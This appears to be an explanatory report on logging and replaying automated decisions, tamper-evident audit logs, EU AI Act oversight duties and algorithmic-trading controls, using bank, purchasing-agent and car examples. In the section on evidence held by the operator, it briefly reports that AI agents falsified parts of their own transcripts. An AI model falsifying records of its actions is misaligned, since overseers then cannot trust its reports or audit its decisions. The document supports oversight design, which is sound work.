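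Firms often have most of these items, but in separate places. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 existing log formats. Machine-learning tools record what the model did, rule engines record which rules applied, and other software records the health of the servers. Solozobov found no format that joined these records to a record of who authorised the decision, and proposes one that does. For a purely machine-learned model, the proposed format records the circumstances of the output but not the model's internal reasoning, so an investigator would still need to replay the decision to learn what determined it.

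Groups of agents make this harder. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log holds the whole decision when several agents contribute to it. The purchasing company should therefore give each purchase one identifier, which every agent copies into its log entries. Each entry should also record which earlier entry's output the agent used. An investigator could then trace the misread price to the payment without reading the other 24,000 entries.

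### Changing one thing at a time

People often explain an agent's failure by reading its log and picking the step that looks wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this isn't enough to support a claim about causes. Anyone who says that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the agent to a saved state, change only that part of the history, and let it continue.

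Suppose an investigator restores the purchasing agents to their state at 10:00, corrects the misread price and lets them continue. Even if they then pay the right amount, the misreading may not have been the cause, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the agents might have paid the right amount anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which rerunning the agents without guidance repaired 6.90% of the failures. The investigator should therefore run the purchase many times both with and without the correction. If the agents overpay in 19 of 20 runs without it and in one of 20 runs with it (invented figures), chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

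Saved random seeds make the comparison more accurate. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial process. One step looks up a piece of data, and a later step acts on it, correctly in nine runs out of ten. An irrelevant step comes before both. If an investigator changes the irrelevant step and reruns everything after it with new random numbers, the lookup may also come out differently, so on average the irrelevant step seems to matter exactly as much as the lookup. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the irrelevant step has no measured effect, as it should.

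The method can still miss a cause. In about one run in ten of Mahale's example, the lookup also shows no effect because its direct contribution and its influence on the later step cancel out. Finding no effect in a single replay therefore doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

Mahale derives twelve requirements for logs from this kind of analysis. One requirement is that each random number should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number, so that changing a step doesn't shift all the random numbers after it. Engineers can do this with no extra effort if they plan for it from the start, but they can't add it to old logs. Nobody has yet tried all twelve requirements on a working system.

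### Why a replay can fail

A replay of the bank's decision must use the saved credit record. If the bank fetches the record again a month later, it may have changed because the applicant has paid off a debt. An altered replay of the purchasing agents is harder. An agent that sees the correct price may decide to ask another supplier for a quote, and the log contains no reply because the agent didn't make that request in the original run.

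Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. If a replayed agent has access to the real payment account, it will pay the supplier again. Mahale wants every tool labeled as having reversible or irreversible effects, so that the replay software can block those with irreversible effects and record that it blocked them.

When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may, without notice, update it or retire the version that made the decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for developers, including whether the log records each use of an outside component and its version. Such a record would at least show that the model had changed. To run the old version, the company would need a contract requiring the provider to keep it available.

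Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice, and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how the hardware divides up the work.

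To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The numerical difference is usually too small to matter, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

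Mahale recounts that in 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

The differences can affect what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 188 requests in which a model had to call a function, such as a command to another program. In two cases, the model produced a different call when only the shape of the batch changed. If the same rate of about 1% held for the purchasing agents, a company that made thousands of payments would regularly find replays that didn't match.

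### What repeatable language models cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, brought the loss down to about 34%. The loss of throughput also affects users who don't need repeatable answers. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests at once, and making one of them repeatable in this way cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

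Newer methods add less overhead. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks the answers that must be repeatable, and redoes any part that differs from the standard result. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of the work that the hardware receives, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than the rewritten operations allow. Qi and colleagues fix the layout of the batch for the protected request. The response time of one version of their method was only 0.5% to 0.8% longer than that of ordinary batching in the software library PyTorch. Each team tested its own method on its own setup, so these figures don't show which is best.

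A "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee identical results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic only if the same model, setup, prompt and random seed produce the same numbers for picking each word, down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program. Most configurations passed every comparison with one Llama model, but with a smaller Gemma model, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every type of test. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

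None of these methods guarantees the same answer after the hardware or software version changes. An investigator should therefore first replay the decision several times without changing anything. Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than the variation between those replays.

The purchasing company does not need repeatable models for much of its work. If the log contains every message and action, an investigator can read what the agents did without running them again. Repeatability matters when somebody asks what the agents would have done if the price had been correct. The bank's task is easier if its model is made of decision trees, because they take far less computation to rerun than a large language model.

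### How much to store

Suppose the bank's record of one decision takes up 5 kilobytes. At 200 decisions a second, the bank writes one megabyte a second, which is 86.4 gigabytes a day and about 16 terabytes over six months. One large hard drive could hold that, though the bank would want several copies. Each record is small because it contains the name of the model version rather than the model itself, so the bank must also keep every version it has used.

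The purchasing agents write a tenth as many entries but could need more space, because a language model's input includes all the text it has been given so far. If that comes to 200 kilobytes per entry (an invented figure), the company stores 346 gigabytes a day. It can avoid most of this by storing each document once and referring to it in later entries.

Storing everything is impractical for the car. If its cameras and other sensors produce 500 megabytes a second (also an invented figure), an hour's driving fills 1.8 terabytes. The car can instead keep only the last 30 seconds, or 15 gigabytes, in a buffer that it continuously overwrites unless something triggers a save. Event recorders in vehicles preserve the moments before a crash in the same way.

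The table compares these options for the bank.

| Method | Storage | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of every decision | 16 TB over six months | Nothing that it chose to record |
| Full record of a random 1% | 160 GB over six months | The records of 99 out of 100 applicants who contest a refusal |
| Buffer of the last hour, saved when an alert fires | 3.6 GB per alert | The records of every fault that no monitor noticed in time |

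A buffer has to cover more time than it takes to detect a fault. In the earlier example, the bank's refusal cap tripped after about 30 minutes, so an hour-long buffer would be enough, but a ten-minute one would lose the start of the fault. If the car saves its data only when the automatic brake comes on, it will have no record of the times when the brake should have come on and didn't, so a collision or hard braking by the driver should also trigger a save.

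Solozobov suggests mixing the methods, with brief records for all decisions, more detail for those that cross some threshold, and full records for high-stakes decisions. This makes sense for the car and possibly for the agents. The bank has little reason to store less. Keeping full records of all refusals and only 1% of approvals would take about 5 terabytes instead of 16, but would make it harder to check whether the bank had approved similar applicants from another group.

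### Article 12 and its six months

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release, and for deployers to monitor its operation. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

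The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. As Mahale points out, credit scoring has no such list, so the provider decides how much detail to record.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The technical documentation, which describes the system in general, must be kept for ten years. For banks, the logs fall under existing record-keeping rules for financial services, which Mahale says lawmakers didn't design for tracing causes. He recommends keeping logs for ten years too, which would mean storing about 315 terabytes for the invented bank.

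Mahale also criticises the timing, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 took effect sixteen months before anyone must keep the logs that could support such an explanation. The gap may be smaller in practice, since probably few people can use that right before December 2027 either.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet the letter of the logging duty in Article 12 and still not support human oversight under Article 14, if nobody can tell from it how the recorded events relate to the question at issue. A bank's list of 17 million timestamped scores would be such a log.

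### The draft European standard

The law leaves the details of logging to a technical standard, but Mahale found that the Commission's request for that standard only requires the drafters to cover all elements of Article 12, so it doesn't supply the missing detail either.

In May 2026, the European standards body CEN sent out for comment a draft of prEN 18229-1, the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It plans to publish the final version in May 2027. Only a sample of the draft is public. The draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from automatically generated logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

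This requires less than replay does. The bank could prove that it used the approved model on loan applications, as intended, and still be unable to explain why the model refused a particular applicant. If the approved model was biased, the log would show that it had worked as its provider had described. The definition also mentions authorities and providers, but not the people affected.

The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that doesn't occur, such as when a brake fails to come on or a check never runs.

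The draft also makes the required level of traceability depend on the hazard. The provider must choose a level that suits the system's intended purpose and assess the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of characteristics. One characteristic is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant who lost a flat may learn only two years later, from a study of the bank's refusals, that the model was at fault. On a natural reading of the draft, six months of logs would then not be enough. The rule is sensible, but a provider has to estimate in advance how long a harm might stay hidden.

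Anyone who follows the draft European standard must also follow at least part of an international standard it refers to, ISO/IEC 24970. According to the European project StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an "information model", a shared structure for the records. It is meant for use with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on the draft version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, now refers to a 2026 edition and a European version in its final draft.

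### Whether a replay can justify a decision

A perfect replay shows that the bank's model would reject the same applicant again, but not that the rejection was justified. A sceptic could conclude that logs are useful to engineers but do not help the applicant.

Altered replays give a partial answer. The bank could rerun a day's 5.2 million refusals, changing only the applicant's gender. If 52,000 became acceptances, 1% of the refusals depended on gender, and the bank would have to defend that or correct the model. The test can miss indirect discrimination, because the model might infer gender from a job title that the bank left unchanged. People must still decide which influences are unacceptable, but they can argue about a postcode or a job title much more usefully once they know it changed the result.

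### Private data in the log

A record detailed enough to replay a decision contains what the bank knew about the applicant, so anyone who stole the log would have the financial details of millions of people. The bank can leave out anything the model didn't use, such as the applicant's phone number, and replace her name with a code whose key it stores elsewhere. But it can't redact the inputs the model did use without spoiling the replay. For example, if it deletes postcodes, nobody can test whether the model relied on them.

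Longer retention increases the risk. Mahale acknowledges that he hasn't analysed how his ten-year proposal fits with data-protection law, which limits how long firms may store personal data. Firms could compromise by keeping full records for as long as applicants can realistically complain, and after that only a small random sample with the most identifying details removed. The sample could still reveal a pattern of bias, but the record of an applicant who complained late would probably have been deleted.

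### Evidence in the operator's hands

The bank writes and stores the log and would probably run the replay, so it could delete embarrassing records or replay the decision with a better model than the one it used.

Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. The software computes a hash of each record, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character, and includes it in the next record. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the record after it. The bank could still hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so it should send the latest hash to an outside custodian every few minutes. It then can't rewrite earlier records without creating a mismatch with the custodian's copy. The bank should also deposit a hash of each model version, so that an auditor can check that the replay uses the right one.

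The bank can also keep the hashes after deleting the personal data they were computed from. Solozobov notes that permanent records conflict with the right to erasure, and that some designs therefore store personal data outside the permanent record.

These measures protect only what the bank has already recorded. Solozobov describes an early secure log that prevents undetected changes to old entries but can't stop an intruder who takes over the machine from deleting entries or adding false ones. Secure storage also doesn't correct a record that was false when it was written. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so software outside the agents' control should write the log.

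An outside custodian can hold a full encrypted copy of the log as well as the hashes, with a key that the bank releases only to an authority or a court. This protects against deletion but gives thieves another copy to attack. To detect refusals that the bank never logged, an auditor needs evidence from elsewhere. For example, the auditor could compare the number of refusals in the log with the number of refusal letters sent by the bank's mailing company.

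## Electronic trading: oversight rules already written for machine speed

Investment firms in the EU must already check their own electronic trading logs against the records of the exchanges and brokers they deal with, much as the bank's auditor would. This duty is part of the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price and size of an order. These rules are the fullest real-world test of whether lawmakers can specify oversight of a system that nobody can follow in real time. Two American failures show the problems such rules must address.

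### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, found no market manipulation. The trigger was a single firm selling E-Minis, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect its investments. Drum (2010) put the sale at $4 billion and did not find the conclusion reassuring, since regulators can at least police manipulation.

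The firm left the sale to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade rapidly, absorbed the first sales and then started selling too. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. If such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 (invented figures), the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

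At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (IFM, 2011). The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

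Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program went on selling until 2:51, so the recovery began while it was still selling. The pause plausibly gave buyers time to come in, though a single recovery can't prove it. The market was still fragile. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

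According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after a big news event. A trader can hardly find out why a price is falling in that time, even if they can react to it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had far more warning. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, malfunctioned. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

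A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg was designed to stop when an order had been filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never tested Power Peg again. As a result, when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out new orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

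From about 8:01 that morning, another of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the employees had nearly an hour and a half to prevent the harm. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At the market opening, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm and could not stop orders. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million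 a second, and an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders in about a second.

The technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would have been better to disconnect the router first and look for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident.

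Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule had applied for a year when the router failed, and Knight had concluded that it was in compliance. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight only took steps to prevent that same mistake.

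### Before, during and after the trade

Rule 15c3-5 applies to US brokers with direct access to the markets. In the EU, firms engaged in algorithmic trading must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The table sorts the main duties by when they take effect and includes the trading halts that apply to everyone in a US market.

| | EU: Regulation 2017/589 | US: Rule 15c3-5 and trading halts |
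|---|---|---|
| Before trading starts | Tests outside the live system; a designated person authorises each launch or substantial update | A written description of the risk controls; credit and capital limits set in advance |
| Before each order reaches the market | Automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages; a cut-off after a set number of repeated executions | Controls to keep out orders that exceed the credit, capital, price or size limits, or that look like duplicates |
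| During trading | Monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function; alerts within five seconds; the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Halts in one share or the whole market after a steep price move |
| After the trade | Comparison of logs with outside records; alerts about possible manipulation by the end of the next trading day; an annual self-assessment | An annual review of the controls; an annual certification by the chief executive |

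These laws contain few numbers. Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" limits, and the EU's regulation also lets each firm choose its own limits on price and size. This is reasonable, because a limit that suits a large bank would hardly restrain a small firm, but supervisors must then judge whether each firm has chosen well. The EU does set numbers for testing. Once a year, firms must run their systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months.

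The cut-off for repeated executions would suit a failure like Knight's. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published non-binding guidance on these controls in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader before an order reaches a limit. Firms must have hard blocks. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. That seems wise, given how readily Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

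ESMA also expects firms that split a large order into smaller ones to check the running total as well as each part. Knight's router had no control comparing the orders it sent with those it had received, so it could send millions of small orders to fill 212 incoming ones.

The five-second limit covers only the alert. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and lost $850,000 in that time. The regulation sets no limit in seconds for the response. Staff must act "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert. If an employee had needed two minutes to understand the alert, Knight would have lost another $20 million. The companion rule for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, also requires alerts within five seconds.

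The EU calls the ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately "kill functionality". It would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

US exchanges can stop trading for much longer than the five-second pause. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Exchanges later replaced these halts with moving price bands. Under market-wide circuit breaker levels that took effect in 2013, a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A 15-minute halt gives people some chance to find out what has happened.

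Investigators need accurate clocks to reconstruct events. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) set the EU's limits on clock error until 1 March 2026. According to A-Team Insight, it allowed a trading venue's clock to differ from universal time by one millisecond, or less than 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for faster systems. Two clocks each a millisecond out could disagree by two milliseconds, the time in which Knight made about three trades. The Commission's 2025 replacement regulation also covers clock synchronisation.

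### Who sent the order, and why

None of these rules requires a firm to explain why an algorithm placed a particular order. The EU's regulation requires traceability instead. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it sends to a venue. For each material change to its trading software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Its surveillance system must be able to replay past orders and trades. Compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work.

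This is enough for most purposes because the other party to a trade seldom needs a reason. Someone who buys shares from a program gets them at the agreed price, whatever made the program sell. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, needs the reason to contest the refusal. Reasons matter more in trading when a regulator suspects market manipulation, since an order that looks innocent may be part of a scheme. Firms must therefore look for suspicious patterns across many orders.

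Machine learning makes a general understanding harder to achieve. ESMA notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor Regulation 2017/589 specifically addresses AI, but it takes the duty to understand algorithms to mean that they should be explainable. Firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA doesn't say what the explanation should contain, so a firm could probably meet this requirement with a good explanation of the model as a whole.

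ESMA warns that many small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component. It also says that firms should consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits.

A firm can't avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by having a trader authorise every order. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading, because the computer has determined the order's price, timing or size. The trader's approval may be useful, but the firm also needs the automatic limits.

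### Whether the controls work

Recent reviews suggest that firms have the required controls but don't always manage them well. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms under the British version of the EU's regulation. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers. But some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for them. Some firms had left whole parts of the regulation out of their self-assessments.

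Some firms tested their algorithms against past periods of market stress, adding new periods as they occurred, while others tested only a narrow range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations, and some had little technical understanding of how the seller had developed them. In some firms, a few employees had to handle many alerts about possible market abuse, the same staffing problem as at the invented bank.

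A flash crash hit the Nordic markets in 2022, although the EU's regulation was already in force. ESMA and national regulators followed up in 2024 by reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

This is good evidence that supervisors can check compliance with such duties and find specific faults. It is much weaker evidence that the controls prevent crashes, because neither regulator reports how many erroneous orders the controls stopped or missed. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control is triggered, but the count can't show whether a limit that never trips is well chosen or far too loose. Firms can find out by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test system. ESMA expects them to test the controls before first use and after any incident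 that suggests the controls aren't working.

### How far the analogy goes

Trading has four features that make such rules easier to write. A central venue can halt trading for everyone, losses are all measured in money, firms can cancel orders, and regulators license the firms. The other three cases share only some of these features.

**A central venue.** The CME could stop every trade in E-Minis at once because all of them passed through its systems. But it could not stop trading in the shares behind the index, where a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45. Credit has no such venue. A bank can halt its own model, and a provider might be able to halt one that several banks use, but applicants could still go elsewhere. Cars have no central venue either, and pausing a moving car's software would be dangerous. The purchasing company's payment software is a small central venue, because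 every payment must pass through it. But the company can't halt the suppliers' agents or recall emails that its own agents have already sent.

**Losses in one unit.** A trading firm can add up its positions in dollars and block any order that would push the total over a limit. The purchasing company can limit its spending the same way, but not leaks of confidential data. The bank can count its own losses in euros, but the greatest harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant and doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Knight's trades also hurt others by moving prices, but Knight itself lost enough to have a strong reason to prevent such trades. With cars, engineers can count false alarms and collisions, but they can't use a total in euros to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one injury.

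**Cancellable orders.** A trading firm can withdraw an order until someone executes it. The bank can withdraw a refusal that it hasn't yet sent, and the purchasing company can often cancel an order before the supplier ships the goods, but both would have to build in a delay to make much use of these options. A car can release its brakes, but only after it has slowed down in front of the driver behind.

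**Trading firms are licensed**, so supervisors know which firms trade, can demand their self-assessments and can act against those that break the rules. Licensing carries over best to credit, because banks already have licences and supervisors. It carries over partly to cars, whose makers must meet safety rules before they can sell a model but are not present when the car brakes. It doesn't carry over to the purchasing agents, because a company needs no special licence to let software agents order its supplies. A regulator might not know the agents exist until something goes wrong.

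## What AI law requires when no human can intervene in time

The EU's trading rules require a firm to raise an alert within five seconds and to be able to cancel all its orders immediately. The AI Act covers products as different as loan software and surgical robots, so it describes human oversight in general terms and sets no time limits. It also has no explicit rule for a system that acts before anyone could stop it, so whether such a system is lawful depends on how one reads a few phrases in Article 14.

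### What Article 14 asks for

Providers must design high-risk systems to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) for as long as they are in use. Thorough testing before release is therefore not enough. The oversight must deal particularly with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system when that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build a cap on refusals into the bank's software, or specify that the deployer must review refused files daily.

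The provider must also enable overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

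None of these abilities comes with a deadline, so any time limit has to come from the word "effectively". A stop button that takes effect a minute after the harm is still a stop button, but the oversight would not be effective.

The duty on automation bias is weak because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further in its non-binding guide to the article. It recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. This works like hiding false invoices among the purchasing company's payments.

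### Two people for every match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule's value depends on the word "separately". Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer confirms one in five false matches. Both will confirm only one in 25 if they judge independently, but one in five if the second copies the first's answer.

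Recital 73, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation. It also suggests that automatically recording their verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But the logs would record two verifications even if both reviewers clicked without looking at the faces.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. People who could be arrested or deported because of a false match may therefore lack its protection.

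### What providers and deployers owe each other

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures. AESIA advises providers to move from general information to particular cases, adapt the language to each reader and use counterfactuals. That would help a bank clerk with a refusal on hold. (The refused applicant's own right to an explanation comes from Article 86.)

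Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The German engineering association VDE lists other duties, including ensuring that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

The clerk who must sign 1,600 refusals a day may well have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, but she doesn't have enough time to read the files. The article also requires "support", so the bank complies only if support doesn't include that time. That would be a strange reading, but the article doesn't explicitly rule it out.

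The deployer's oversight also depends on what the provider has built. If the software sends every refusal as soon as the model produces it, even a well-trained clerk with full authority cannot stop one from going out.

### Which of the three cases the Act covers

The bank's model is a high-risk system, and adding a clerk wouldn't change that. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission says in draft guidelines that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and therefore doesn't affect its classification.

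The purchasing agents probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since Annex III doesn't list buying supplies, but their provider's marketing could change that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them. A firm that sells agents "for any office job", including screening job applicants, might therefore have to comply with Article 14 even if one customer uses them only to order paper. If that customer later uses them to screen applicants, it may take on the provider's duties.

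The Act mostly doesn't cover the emergency brake, but for a different reason. EU vehicle legislation is listed in Section B of Annex I, and according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Act doesn't directly govern products under Section B laws for most purposes. Instead, those laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight.

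The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and that these should apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers will eventually have to do the same for cars, which will mean deciding what effective human oversight of an emergency brake could be.

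### The case that such a system is unlawful

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as a high-risk use. Imagine a surgical robot that corrects the position of its blade hundreds of times a second, where a wrong correction could cut an artery before the surgeon could react. A strict reading of Article 14 would bar anyone from selling this robot in the EU.

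The main support for this reading is that the duty to make effective oversight possible has no exception. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to building measures into the system. If that isn't feasible, the provider must specify measures for the deployer to take, and the article lists no option to omit both.

The overseer must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation". That seems to mean the operation the surgeon is performing, so it would not be enough for the manufacturer to adjust the robot next month. Excellent test results alone are not enough either, because the article is mainly concerned with risks that remain after the provider has met the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

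Nannini and colleagues are similarly strict about agents. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Their concern is traceability, but the same principle applies to speed. If a system's properties make a requirement impossible to meet, the provider must change the system or keep it off the market.

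### The case that other measures can suffice

The more lenient reading relies on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which govern the whole list of abilities. A power to veto each of the robot's corrections is hardly "appropriate" if the surgeon can't use it. The article also requires oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". An engineer who reviews the robot's records every week and tightens its limits is overseeing it during that period.

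The power to "reverse" an output points the same way, since people can only reverse something that has already happened. Lawmakers evidently accepted some correction after the fact, at least for harms that can be undone. (A cut artery may not be one of them.)

Recital 73 gives this reading its best support. Its oversight measures include, "where appropriate", built-in operational constraints that the system can't override, such as a limit on how far the robot's blade can move. But the recital also says the system should respond to its human operator, so a robot that stayed within its limits but ignored the surgeon's stop pedal would not fit the description. And although recitals help courts interpret a law, they can't override its articles.

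AESIA similarly observes that people often can't intervene in every decision a system makes, and that it may not be desirable for them to. When people can exercise less oversight, it says, the provider and deployer need more demanding verification and governance. AESIA still wants a human present at some point in the process.

The two-person rule requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output, but lawmakers applied it only to biometric identification. This shows that Article 14 doesn't generally require people to approve each output. The rule doesn't settle whether someone must be able to step in, which is all the strict reading requires.

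### Which reading is better

The lenient reading fits the article's purpose better, because oversight is supposed to minimise risk. If the robot injured fewer patients than surgeons working without it, banning it for its speed would increase the risk.

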